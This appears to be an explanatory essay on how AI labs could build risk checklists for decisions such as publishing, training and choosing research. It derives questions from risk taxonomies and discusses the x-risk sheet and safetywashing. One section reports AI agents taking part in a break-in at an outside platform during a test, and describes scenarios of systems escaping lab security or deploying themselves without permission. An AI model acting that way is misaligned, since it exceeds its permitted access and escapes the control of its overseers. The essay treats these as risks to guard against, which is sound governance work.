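# Risk checklists at the decision points of an AI lab

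## What a risk checklist is and which decisions it suits

A risk checklist is a fixed set of questions that someone answers in a pre-defined situation to judge whether a decision adds to risk and needs countermeasures. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, could use one in many situations, such as when staff choose research projects, decide how to train a model, publish papers, talk to investors and journalists, or investigate reports of misuse. Hardly any of these decisions could cause a disaster alone, and a lab that formally assesses only new model releases will leave nearly all of them unexamined.

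In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) proposed that labs write short checklists for recurring decision points. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or outperform people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks.) They focus on catastrophic risk, which they loosely define as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. The checklist is one of ten techniques they borrowed from other industries. They describe it in about a page and warn that all ten techniques together will not be enough.

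### Risk assessment and the place of the checklist

Koessler and Schuett take "risk" to mean the possibility that an undesired event will occur. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so both a late product launch and a model that helps someone build a weapon count as risks. Safety engineers define risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give priority to the engineers' definition for advanced AI because its purpose is to protect people rather than a company's plans.

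The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management — Vocabulary* (2022), which reproduces an ISO standard unchanged, defines the three steps of risk assessment. Identification means finding, recognising and describing risks. Analysis means understanding the nature of a risk and determining its level, a combination of consequences and likelihood. Evaluation means comparing the result with criteria the organisation has set, to determine whether the risk is acceptable or tolerable. Suppose a researcher wants to publish a method that makes models better at finding flaws in software. She identifies a risk when she notices that criminals could use the method. She analyses it when she estimates how likely that is and how much damage would follow, given what criminals can already do. Someone then evaluates the risk by comparing her estimate with what the lab is willing to accept. Anything the lab does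 in response, such as cutting a chapter, delaying the paper or dropping it, is risk treatment, which is not part of the assessment.

Koessler and Schuett put the checklist in the evaluation step, but other sources treat it as a way to identify risks. The catalogue they started from, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard *Risk management* (2019), has checklists in its chapter on identifying risk, next to classifications and taxonomies. It has none in its chapter on evaluating the significance of risk. The Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH) also describes checklists as a very simple way to identify risks.

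The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because it depends on what happens after someone answers a question. A checklist that doesn't say what to do with an answer is a tool for identifying risks, whatever its title. If it includes an instruction such as "if yes, do not proceed without review", its writers have already compared that answer with the lab's criteria, and the person filling it in evaluates the risk by following the instruction.

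### The parts of a checklist

A checklist begins with a situation that triggers its use, and people have to be able to recognise that situation without doing the assessment first. "Before you submit a paper" meets this requirement. If the trigger were "when a project becomes dangerous", only someone who had already judged the danger would open the list.

Checklist items can be boxes to tick, yes/no questions or open prompts. TUHH considers closed questions more suitable because their answers are easier to evaluate and lead faster to a concrete result. But closed questions cover only what their writers thought of. Koessler and Schuett suggest open prompts as a partial remedy for these "unknown unknowns", though they concede that answering such prompts takes more expertise.

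A decision rule is an instruction attached to an answer. For example, a "yes" to a particular question might rule out one option or require the employee to consult management. Instead of a decision rule, or in addition to one, a lab can have a reviewer (a particular person, or a governance or risk team) read completed checklists by default. A reviewer is useful because the researcher who answers the questions usually wants the project to go ahead, and can easily answer a question like "could this help an attacker?" in the project's favor. A lab also has to decide whether the checklist is mandatory.

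Several other tools have neighbouring purposes:

- A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, whereas a checklist examines a choice that people are about to make. The gap between the two is real: Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces, while the risks also depend on how developers use and govern those models internally.
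- An impact assessment contains questions about the effects of a decision or project on individuals, society or the environment, and Koessler and Schuett count it as a common type of checklist; a risk checklist can be much narrower, with five questions about a single cause of harm.
- In a safety framework, a company sets out for all its models which levels of risk or dangerous capability trigger which measures, whereas a checklist serves one kind of decision by one employee or team. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* praised one such document for its detailed criteria but wanted more on who makes the decisions and when, which a checklist has to specify if anyone is to use it.
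- A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting; a completed checklist may supply some of the evidence but contains no argument.

### How Koessler and Schuett arrived at their proposal

Koessler and Schuett began with the IEC catalogue and added popular techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They searched guidelines and textbooks, consulted risk managers, and found more than 100 techniques, though the catalogue already contained most of the popular ones. A technique's inclusion in the catalogue shows only that it is popular. BSI, the British standards body, notes on its page for the standard that it makes no recommendation about how effective any technique is in any given circumstance.

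They then removed techniques that apply only to business risks, neglect rare but extreme events, or help people perform routine tasks reliably, along with many that engineers had devised for hardware failures. Among the rest, they favoured techniques that can handle complex interactions between events, combine different people's views or give insight into future developments, and they preferred qualitative methods to quantitative ones. Ten techniques remained, three for identifying risks, five for analysing them and two for evaluating them. The two for evaluating risks are the checklist and the risk matrix, a grid that ranks risks by consequence and likelihood.

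The checklist is unusual among the ten techniques because it does little to untangle complex interactions or forecast anything. Koessler and Schuett give only one reason for including it, that it lets an organisation decentralise risk evaluation. Their checklist is a questionnaire that supports judgement, so trials of checklists in aviation or surgery apply to it only in part. They excluded checklists that help a trained person perform a known routine without omissions, such as a pilot's landing checklist, because no routine task at an AI lab seemed capable of causing a catastrophe if an employee got it wrong. Koessler and Schuett added that this exclusion should lapse if employees came to oversee dangerous AI systems. That condition looks closer now than in 2023, as Charnock and colleagues treat the monitoring of AI agents inside the lab, and the permissions those agents hold, as central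 to managing risk.

Koessler and Schuett name five situations for the checklist and give an example question for each. In them, "capabilities" are what a model can do, "misuse" is harm that someone intends, and "competitive dynamics" are the pressure that labs' actions put on other labs to move faster or spend less on safety.

| Decision point | Question it raises |
|---|---|
| Choosing a research project | How far will it advance capabilities, and how far safety? |
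| Choosing a model's architecture (its basic design) or training | What does each option gain in performance, and how much risk does it add? |
| Publishing research | What will be the effects on competitive dynamics and misuse? |
| Communicating with people outside the lab | What will be the effects on competitive dynamics? |
| Monitoring a deployed model | What instances of misuse have occurred? |

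These questions are prompts for a checklist and fall well short of a finished one because they lack decision rules. The monitoring question is the easiest, since staff can answer it from records, at least for misuse they have detected. The other four require predictions, and an engineer preparing a conference talk has no special knowledge of how a rival company will react to it.

Koessler and Schuett recommend checklists for "relatively frequent situations that in sum may substantially affect catastrophic risks", and they chose the five situations by this criterion. It excludes frequent decisions that have no substantial effect on these risks even in sum, such as booking a meeting room. It also excludes rare decisions with large effects, such as starting a lab's largest training run, for which a lab can do a dedicated study. Before deployment, for instance, they recommend the Delphi technique,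 in which experts make forecasts anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their forecasts. This can take from days to months, so it would be impractical for each of several hundred papers and talks.

Koessler and Schuett only "encourage" labs to use checklists, the weakest of their three grades of recommendation. They "strongly recommend" risk typologies and taxonomies, which are classifications of risks derived from concepts and from data respectively. The two don't state a rule for the grades, but their reasons are easy to infer from what they write about each technique. Risk managers in other industries regard a classification as indispensable. It guards against blind spots and gives managers and researchers a common picture of the risks. Other techniques also depend on it, and Koessler and Schuett think a lab needs a classification before it can produce checklists.

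Writing and filling in a checklist takes time from other work, and employees who find it a burden may ignore it or tick the boxes without thinking. But a lab can reuse a checklist many times, and people who regularly answer questions about risk may start to think about risk without a form to prompt them. Checklists are more worthwhile in larger organisations, which make more routine decisions. Koessler and Schuett thought they were most relevant to the larger companies, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

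### The arithmetic of many small decisions

The claim that small decisions matter in sum has a simple mathematical form. Let a lab make *n* decisions, independent of one another, each with the same probability *p* of contributing to a serious incident. The probability that all of them turn out harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one incident is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Every number in the examples that follow is invented. Suppose a lab makes 400 decisions in a year, each with a 0.05% chance, or one in 2,000, of causing a serious incident. That risk is too small to worry about for any single decision, but the chance of at least one serious incident during the year is 1 − 0.9995^400, or about 18%. If a checklist prevents 40% of these incidents, the chance per decision falls to 0.03% and the chance for the year to about 11%.

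In a lab that makes 4,000 such decisions, the same checklist lowers the chance of at least one incident only from about 86% to 70%, but it prevents ten times as many incidents on average as in the smaller lab (0.8 a year against 0.08). For a large lab, the expected number of incidents, *n* times *p*, is therefore a better measure of the checklist's benefit.

Whether the checklist is worth having depends on costs too. Let *s* be the share of incidents that it averts, *L* the loss from one incident, *c* the cost of one use and *D* the cost of developing the checklist. It pays for itself if

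*n*(*p*·*s*·*L* − *c*) > *D*.

The expression in brackets is the net gain from a single use. If it is negative, the lab loses more money the more often it uses the checklist. If it is positive, *n* determines how quickly the lab recovers its development costs. With the figures above, a loss of $50 million, a cost of $500 per use and $200,000 for development, each use averts an expected loss of $10,000, and the lab gains $3.8 million in a year before development costs. A start-up with only 20 such decisions a year would gain $190,000 and fall just short of breaking even in the first year, which illustrates Koessler and Schuett's point about size.

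The cost per use, *c*, is easy to underestimate because it includes false alarms. If the checklist flags 5% of harmless decisions, reviewers will receive about 20 false alarms a year, compared with an expected 0.08 decisions that would have gone wrong. The cost must include the reviewers' time and the value lost when a review delays or stops a good project.

Both formulas rest on assumptions that an AI lab cannot take for granted. One is that decisions go wrong independently of each other. Suppose all 400 decisions depend on the same mistaken belief, such as that a certain filter reliably blocks requests for help with weapons. In the extreme case, they all go well or all go wrong together. The chance of at least one incident then drops from 18% to 0.05%, but any failure brings 400 incidents at once. The expected number of incidents is unchanged, so the cost condition still holds, but only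 if 400 simultaneous losses are exactly 400 times as bad as one. They may be worse than that, because a society that can absorb one disaster may not be able to absorb many in the same month.

A checklist's misses are also correlated. A question that its writers forgot is missing on all 400 occasions, so an average of 40% averted may hide a whole class of risk that the checklist never averts. Some decisions are also harmful only in combination, such as publishing two papers that are each harmless until someone reads them together. A single *p* can't describe either case. How to add up risks that depend on one another is an open problem beyond checklists too. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers tend to assess risks one at a time in their safety frameworks, and that criteria for the total risk are often absent or implicit.

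The value of *p* is also unknown. Koessler and Schuett observe that catastrophic risks from AI have never materialised and most likely will not do so more than once, so there is no frequency to measure. A lab's own clean record is poor evidence, because after 400 decisions without an incident the usual 95% upper limit on *p* is still about 0.75%, fifteen times the value in the example. If *p* were instead a tenth of the value in the example, the checklist would exactly break even. Koessler and Schuett still think that quantification is worth attempting, since it makes concerns concrete and easier to compare, while Ziosi and colleagues warn that compressing uncertainty into a score risks false precision. A range of values for *p* addresses both points better than a single figure. If the decision to adopt the checklist changes within that range, the lab knows that its decision depends on a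 guess about *p*.

The loss *L* poses a different problem because it has no agreed upper bound for the worst outcomes. Koessler and Schuett include human extinction among catastrophic risks. If *L* is large enough, any checklist with the slightest chance of helping meets the condition, however tedious it is, so the condition can't be used to distinguish good checklists from bad ones. The usual solution is to count only the company's own losses, which limits *L* but leaves out nearly everyone who would suffer the harm.

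Staff time is limited, and a lab can use that limit instead. When two checklists guard against the same kind of loss, the lab can ignore *L* and rank them by *p*·*s*/*c*, the reduction in risk for each hour or dollar spent. It then needs to judge *p* only in relative terms, for example whether a careless publication is more likely to do harm than a careless interview.

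## How a classification of risks becomes a list of questions

If staff wrote the questions by brainstorming, they would mostly think of risks that they already work on or have read about in the news. Koessler and Schuett suggest using a classification of risks, both to find the situations that need a checklist and to decide what to ask in them. They don't explain how to get from the classification to the questions. One simple way is to draw a grid with risk categories as rows and decision points as columns, and to look in each cell for ways that the decision could increase the risk.

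### Classifications a lab could start from

The simplest classification divides AI risks into misuse, accidents and structural risks. Accidents are harms that nobody intends, and structural risks arise from the interaction of economic, political and social forces. GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI*, which summarises an article by Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), explains why misuse and accidents aren't enough. AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence, for example, without any malicious user or faulty system.

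Negligence fits this scheme badly. A lab that cuts its testing short and releases a harmful model intended no harm, but "accident" may sound too kind. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader took its author to mean that negligence could account for a large part of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. The AI researcher Rohin Shah thought that the word "accident" need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The label matters less for a checklist, because a question about skipped precautions can go under either heading, but the writer may leave the question out because neither heading makes it an obvious one to include.

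Koessler and Schuett also reproduce a typology of existential risks that Clarke published in 2022. It has four sources of risk:

- a takeover by AI systems that seek power and whose goals differ from those of people
- AI that makes other existential risks worse, for instance by helping someone to create a deadly pathogen
- AI that worsens the conditions in which such risks grow, such as conflict between states
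- conflict between powerful AI systems

The category of worsening conditions is valuable for a checklist because it draws attention to decisions that hurt nobody directly.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sorted large-scale harms by who is responsible and what they intended. Their classification is a decision tree, which starts with whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is accountable for the technology. If there is no such group, the harm belongs under "diffusion of responsibility". An example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes. If there is such a group, the category depends on what its members expected:

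- If they expected no major impact on society, the harm is "bigger than expected".
- If they expected a major impact but no substantial risk, it is "worse than expected".
- If they expected the risk but did not intend harm, it is "willful indifference".
- If they intended harm, it is weaponisation, either by criminals or by a state.

The tree refers to the intentions of the technology's creators, which matters when someone else uses it. If a stranger plans an attack with a lab's chatbot, that is misuse in the three-category scheme. It would count as "worse than expected" or "willful indifference" in the tree, depending on whether the lab foresaw the danger. This is less comfortable for the lab but more useful, because staff can write down what they expect before they make a decision.

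Critch and Russell call their tree a taxonomy, and Koessler and Schuett call it one too. By Koessler and Schuett's definitions, though, it is closer to a typology, because it is based on concepts rather than data. They acknowledge that the two often blend in practice. They advise using typologies for catastrophes, on which there are no data, and taxonomies for the sources of catastrophic risk, on which there are some data.

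The largest collection comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, extracted 777 risks from 43 existing classifications. By March 2026 the count had reached 1,725 risks from 74 documents, according to Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*. They found that they could not fit everything into a single scheme, because a cause such as "diffusion of responsibility" doesn't correspond to any one hazard such as "noisy training data". They therefore built two taxonomies:

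- The Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment.
- The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and failures and limitations of AI systems. The current version, in MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, divides these into 24 subdomains.

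Both taxonomies are based on other people's lists of risks rather than records of incidents. A subdomain with many entries is therefore one that many people have written about, but its risks are not necessarily likely or severe.

The EU Code of Practice, which providers of general-purpose AI models can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has a much shorter list. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the Code's four systemic risks as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Code also describes features that providers can use to select risks, such as high speed and effects that are hard to reverse. A company that follows the Code must address the four listed risks, so it may be tempted to consider only those.

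Chin describes each risk by seven attributes instead of placing it in one category. They include whether anyone intends the harm, whether the model causes it by succeeding or by failing at something, and whether one AI agent or several are involved. He then lists countermeasures for different attributes. For intentional harm, they include checking customers' identities, and for harm involving several agents, mapping how the agents interact. These lists are a good place to look for decision rules.

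### From the grid to the questions

Deriving the questions from the classification takes six steps. The example is the risk that someone uses AI to build a biological weapon, considered when a team is choosing how to train a model.

1. Write the categories of risk down the side of a sheet and the decision points along the top.
2. For each cell, ask how this decision could raise this risk, and write the answer in one sentence. In the example, training a model on detailed laboratory protocols could give it knowledge that helps an attacker.
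3. Drop the cells for which nobody can think of a plausible route from the decision to the harm, and note why. An interview with a journalist, for instance, hardly affects how much electricity a data centre uses.
4. Turn each remaining sentence into a question that the person making the decision can answer. "Will this data make the model dangerous?" is a research problem, whereas "Does the data include laboratory protocols for dangerous pathogens?" has an answer.
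5. Name the evidence that would settle the question. Here it is a search of the training data, with the results attached to the form.
6. Attach a decision rule, such as "if yes, remove the protocols or get approval from the head of biosecurity before training starts".

The team fills in the grid row by row, and each column then serves as a checklist for employees. For example, a researcher who is about to submit a paper uses all the questions in the "publishing research" column.

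Detailed classifications produce more questions than anyone will answer. Pairing each type of risk with each of the five decision points that Koessler and Schuett name gives 15 cells for misuse, accident and structural risk, 30 for Critch and Russell's six types, and 120 for MIT's 24 subdomains. Even with one question per cell, a checklist based on the MIT subdomains could have up to 24 questions at a single decision point. Koessler and Schuett want checklists to be as short and simple as possible, and the best-known form for research projects, the x-risk sheet, has 15 questions. Writers can merge questions that rely on the same evidence, such as two that require searching the training data. If the list is still too long, they can keep the questions that reduce risk most for each minute of an employee's time.

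Researchers have used similar grids for related purposes. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) classifies over 1,000 governance documents under several taxonomies, including one of risks and one of stages in the life of an AI system. This suggests that the two dimensions are practical for sorting documents, but it isn't evidence that questions derived from them prevent harm.

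Combining entries from two lists can also reveal risks that neither list contains. Koessler and Schuett use a general typology of catastrophes that lists food chains as a critical system and cognitive biases as a reason why prevention fails. They combine the two to identify the risk that the food supply breaks down because people put too much trust in AI systems to run it.

Step 3, in which the team drops cells, is the easiest to get wrong. Researchers at Google DeepMind drew a grid of accident risks, with technical causes along the top and paths to catastrophe down the side. In the version that Koessler and Schuett reproduce, two of the six cells contain only a question mark. The researchers had found no scenario for those combinations in the literature, but the combinations may still be dangerous. The same is true of a cell that a checklist team drops because nobody can think of a route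 to catastrophe. Someone from a different field should therefore review the dropped cells, and the team should return to them whenever it updates the grid.

### Competitive dynamics at five decision points

The row on competitive dynamics is difficult to fill in because no single decision creates the pressure between labs and no victim reports it. The MIT AI Risk Repository has a subdomain of that name. It covers AI developers and governments that race for strategic or economic advantage and are therefore more likely to release unsafe systems.

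Critch and Krueger (2020) write in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that teams hoping to win such a race may divert resources from safety even if they know the dangers, and that security measures are harder to put in place in a hurry. They therefore treat a race as a social condition that makes several kinds of disaster more likely, rather than as a disaster in itself.

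Koessler and Schuett raise competitive dynamics at only two of their five decision points, publishing research and communicating with people outside the lab. The grid forces its writers to consider the other three as well, and there is a plausible route to harm in each:

- **Choosing a research project.** If a project succeeds in giving a model an ability that no competitor has shown, competitors may start similar projects to catch up.
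- **Choosing an architecture or training method.** The quicker of two options may owe some of its speed to shorter safety tests. A lab that chooses it for that reason also makes it harder for slower competitors to keep their own tests.
- **Publishing research.** A paper with enough detail can save competitors months of work and bring the next round of the race forward.
- **Communicating with people outside the lab.** A hint about a release date may lead another company to bring its own release forward.
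- **Monitoring a deployed model.** After a case of misuse, staff may hesitate to switch off a feature that a competitor still offers.

A lab could turn these routes into the following questions.

| Decision point | Question | Evidence | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a research project | Would success give the lab a capability that no competitor has shown in public? | Competitors' papers, model documentation and test results | If yes, a reviewer considers how competitors would react before the project gets funding |
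| Choosing an architecture or training method | Does the plan for the faster option omit or shorten any safety work in the plan for the slower one? | The two plans, side by side | If yes, restore the safety work or take the slower option |
| Publishing research | Could a competitor use the paper to reproduce a gain in capability that is not yet public? | A search of earlier papers, and a colleague's list of the steps a reader would still have to work out | If yes, do not submit without review |
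| Communicating with people outside the lab | Does the draft contain a release date, a capability or a comparison with a competitor that the lab has not yet made public? | The draft and the lab's earlier public statements | If yes, the governance team reads the draft before anyone sends it |
| Monitoring a deployed model | Has anyone cited a competitor's product as a reason to leave a feature on, or a safeguard off, after misuse? | Incident records and messages about the decision | If yes, someone outside the product team decides |

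None of these questions requires an employee to predict what a competitor will do. An engineer preparing a talk only has to check whether her slides mention an unannounced release date. Some cases still require a prediction, and under the decision rules these go to a reviewer, who sees many of them and has more time for each.

For its largest decisions, a lab can go further and consult professional forecasters. Koessler and Schuett report that OpenAI did this before it released GPT-4, and that the forecasters predicted a delay would reduce competitive dynamics. Koessler and Schuett also recommend causal mapping, in which a group draws a diagram of how events influence one another, because competition involves feedback that a simple chain of causes can't represent.

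Making the questions answerable means that they measure something slightly different from the risk. A paper may contain no new capability and still alarm competitors, for instance by revealing how many people now work on a problem. The answer is then "no", and nobody reviews the paper. Conversely, a company that announces unusually thorough safety tests reveals something new, so the answer is "yes", even though the announcement may push competitors to spend more on safety. This is why the rule for communication leads to a review rather than a ban.

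Reviewers can later check how well the questions work by looking at what happened after the decisions they approved. Koessler and Schuett mention three reactions that a lab might watch for after a release: competitors bring out similar models, investors give competitors more money, or founders start new companies. Any of these might have happened anyway, so a single case is weak evidence that the release caused it. But if such reactions regularly follow decisions that were approved after reviewers answered "no" to a question, that question is probably too narrow.

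### What happens when a category is missing

If a risk has no row in the grid, it produces no question, and even employees who fill in the checklist conscientiously won't notice, because their forms will be complete. For example, if a lab had built its grid from the four systemic risks that Chin lists, it would have no row for competitive dynamics, and all five questions in the table would be missing.

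Tests of unreleased models can also cause harm. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test the month before. A lab that classified only the harms of deployed products would have had no row for this break-in, because it happened during a test and involved no customer. A lab could easily end up with such a classification. In the 2024 version of MIT's database, Slattery and colleagues placed 65% of risks after deployment and only 10% before it, with the timing of the rest unclear.

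Other classifications already had a place for harm of this kind. Critch and Krueger included "involuntary deployment" in 2020. In one of their scenarios, developers run experiments on a dangerous system to learn about its risks, and their security measures fail. In another, a running system develops the goal of being deployed and achieves it without permission. The category doesn't fit the break-in exactly, because Critch and Krueger had in mind systems far too powerful for humanity to stop, and because a system can attack an outside company without leaving the lab's computers. Critch and Russell's "bigger than expected" category is broader and includes leaks from a lab. In one of their fictional stories, a company generates hate speech to train a filter, and the collection ends up on the internet. Either category would have given checklist writers a reason to ask how something could get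 out of the lab before release.

The grid would have needed an extra column as well as an extra row, because none of the five decision points in Koessler and Schuett's list concerns running a test. Writers should look for missing decisions as carefully as for missing risks, for example by following a model from the first plan to its withdrawal and noting each point where someone makes a choice.

Koessler and Schuett expect any single typology to miss important risks, so they advise labs to keep at least two complementary typologies of catastrophic risks, along with several taxonomies for each source of risk. Slattery and colleagues' figures from MIT support this expectation. No document in the 2024 version of their repository covered all 23 subdomains it then used. The broadest covered 16, and the average was about seven.

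A second typology helps only if it differs from the first. Just 12% of the documents mentioned competitive dynamics, so a lab that picked two at random would have had about a 23% chance (1 − 0.88²) of finding the subject in at least one of them. It would have needed six for a better than even chance. Choosing two that divide risks on different principles is more efficient. For example, MIT's Domain Taxonomy sorts them by subject, and Critch and Russell's tree sorts them by responsibility. Borrowing a typology also takes much less work than writing a new one. A taxonomy of risks from language models by Google DeepMind researchers, for example, had 23 authors.

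Even a good pair of typologies becomes outdated. Koessler and Schuett suggest a review every three or six months. MIT's collection has roughly kept to this pace, with versions in August 2024, December 2024, April 2025 and December 2025, although the last interval was eight months (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). The first version lacked the subdomain "multi-agent risks", which covers conflict, collusion and cascading failures among AI agents. A lab that copied the taxonomy in 2024 and never updated its copy would have no row for harm that arises when hundreds of agents work together.

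A lab can't avoid these problems just by making its classification exhaustive. Critch and Russell's tree is exhaustive, because any large-scale harm from AI must fall into one of the categories at the ends of its branches, but they warn that this doesn't make a classification useful. Sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also leave none out, yet nobody would learn anything from it. An "other" row in the grid has the same weakness. It covers every risk the writers forgot, but they can't derive a specific question from it.

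### Open and closed questions

An "other" row can still produce an open question, such as "What harm could this decision cause that none of the questions above covers?" How much the answer reveals depends heavily on who gives it.

Suppose a team is about to test a new model. An employee can answer the closed question "Can the model reach the internet from the test environment?" in a few minutes by trying to connect, and a colleague can repeat the attempt. But the question is on the list only if someone thought of internet access when writing it. The open question "How could the model affect anyone outside the lab during this test?" lets people name other routes. A security engineer might remember that the test environment downloads software from an outside server, a connection the model could misuse. But a new employee might write "none", and the reviewer can't tell whether there is no route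 or the employee couldn't think of one.

Open answers also take more work to process. A "yes" can trigger a decision rule automatically, but someone has to read a paragraph and judge whether it describes a serious risk. If hundreds of forms arrive each year and nearly all the paragraphs are empty or repetitive, reviewers will start to skim them and may overlook the one that matters.

A reasonable compromise is a checklist of closed questions with one open question at the end. The lab can ask more open questions where expertise is available, such as when specialists meet to update the classification. If an open answer describes a new route to harm, the team adds it to the grid and writes a closed question about it. After the security engineer's remark about the download server, for example, the team could add a question about whether the test environment connects to any outside server, which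 an employee with no background in security could answer.

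## Choosing a research project

A lab that wants a checklist for choosing research projects can start from the x-risk sheet in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), which is designed to help researchers judge how a safety paper affects existential risk ("x-risk"). Seven of its 15 questions call for a written answer, and the other eight have a box to tick for yes. Every tick is a warning sign, but Hendrycks and Mazeika stress that no single answer is decisive. They give no decision rules, so a lab has to add its own.

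### The questions on the sheet

Questions 1 to 8 concern whether the work is likely to make future AI systems safer. In the first four, researchers explain how the work reduces existential risk, which dangers it affects directly, which contributing factors it affects indirectly, and in what future scenario it could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. Direct dangers include AI systems that seek power or deceive people. Indirect factors include the cost of safety features, the quality of monitoring tools and a company's safety culture. Hendrycks and Mazeika include these factors because failures in complex systems seldom have a single root cause. Researchers would leave most of them out if they had to show that their paper would directly prevent a disaster. The scenario in question 4 distinguishes research that could prevent a catastrophe from research that is merely useful.

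The next four questions have boxes, and a tick points to a reason why a good idea might come to nothing:

- Question 5 is about fragile results, which may rest on strong theoretical assumptions, come only from outdated models or tasks, or depend on finely chosen settings.
- Researchers tick question 6 if no practical system could ever do the task much better than people. In that case, a future AI system at human level could make their work obsolete.
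- Question 7 covers methods that depend on handcrafted features, expert supervision or people who never make mistakes.
- A tick at question 8 means that the method costs a lot of capability or economic value. Companies under competitive pressure would then probably adopt it only if regulations forced them to.

Questions 9 to 14 are meant to detect capabilities externalities, which are gains in a model's general ability as a side effect of safety work. Researchers first explain why the work improves safety more than capability, then describe a way it could nonetheless speed up AI progress or bring existential risks closer. They tick a box if the work advances a task that capabilities researchers usually study, if it serves a general goal such as efficiency, reasoning or planning, or if it improves safety by improving other capabilities. They tick another if it improves a skill that, in people,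 is associated with high general cognitive ability or a long education. Solving abstract puzzles is one such skill, and a project that improved it would probably make a model better at many other things.

Researchers can use Question 15 to note clarifications and uncertainties, including why they ticked a box or left it empty. A reviewer can then disagree with specific reasons.

### A completed sheet

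Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five existing papers. One introduced a form of adversarial training, in which a simulated attacker makes the most damaging small changes it can to each training image, and the classifier learns to give the right answer anyway.

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that a method for making classifiers hard to fool could have long-term value because it is difficult to specify exactly what people want from an AI system. Developers give the system an approximate goal instead, and an advanced system may find behaviour that scores well on that goal but isn't what anyone wanted. Such a system resembles an attacker looking for flaws, so the method might one day make goals hard to exploit too. They concede that small changes to images may turn out to be irrelevant to that problem.

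They tick two of the eight boxes: question 6, presumably because such small changes hardly affect human judgement, and question 8, because adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training considerably more expensive, which is why most image classifiers in real use do without it. They leave all the capability boxes empty, since the method makes models less capable.

The loss of accuracy thus counts against the method in one half of the sheet and for it in the other. A method that reduces capability has no externality, but companies are reluctant to use it. Companies will readily adopt a method that adds capability, but its overall effect on safety is less certain. A method with few ticks in either half would improve safety and leave general capability roughly unchanged.

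### Why a better safety score may not mean a safer model

The questions on capability are included because a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. A more intelligent model can avoid more failures, but it can also do more damage if someone directs it maliciously or people lose control of it. Intelligence doesn't guarantee honesty or kindness, in models or in people. Yet many safety scores rise with capability, so researchers can report a better score just by making the model smarter.

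For example, a model becomes more truthful if it gets more facts right, if its confidence better matches how often it is right (calibration), or if it stops asserting things it doesn't believe (honesty). Getting more facts right is a gain in general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead. Training a model on users' preferences also increases general capability, because users prefer smarter models.

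Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that safety research should improve the balance between safety and general capability, so that models become safer than they would have by default. They add that more cautious researchers should avoid capabilities externalities altogether. They don't regard capability as bad in itself, and expect that humanity will eventually need it to reach its full potential, but plenty of other people are already working on it.

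To show that a method improves the balance between safety and general capability, researchers need to measure its effect on both. The safety metric could be how well a model detects unusual inputs, and the capability metric could be accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

These measurements become more informative when researchers compare them with the usual relationship between the two scores. Suppose that, among existing models, each additional point of capability goes with 0.8 additional points of safety. (All numbers in this example are invented.) If a method changes capability by Δ*C* and safety by Δ*S*, its surplus over the expected change in safety is

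Δ*S* − 0.8 × Δ*C*.

| Method | Change in capability | Change in safety | Expected change in safety | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | +6 | +4 | +2 |
| B | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| C | +5 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| D | −3 | +1 | −2.4 | +3.4 |

Method C would look like a success in a paper that reported only the safety score, although its 4-point gain is what you would expect from its extra capability alone. A and B have the same surplus, but a cautious researcher would prefer B because it has no capabilities externality. D, which resembles adversarial training, has the largest surplus but might still have no effect on the world, because few companies would accept a less capable model.

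The surplus is only as reliable as the slope of 0.8. If the true slope were 1.2, A's expected gain in safety would be 6 points and its surplus would be zero. Researchers should therefore report a range for the slope along with the surplus. They also need to check that the slope applies to their method, since existing models differ in size, data and much else, and a new technique may not follow the same line.

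Hendrycks and Mazeika compared image models' accuracy on ImageNet with their ability to detect anomalies. More accurate models were generally also better at detecting anomalies, but some methods improved detection without a substantial gain in accuracy. This suggests that researchers can make progress on safety separately from accuracy, at least on that task.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale by measuring how strongly scores on a wide range of safety benchmarks correlated with general capability across dozens of models. Many correlated highly with both capability and the amount of computation used in training. Developers could therefore present ordinary capability improvements as advances in safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing". It proposes defining safety research as work on goals that are empirically separable from general progress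 in capability.

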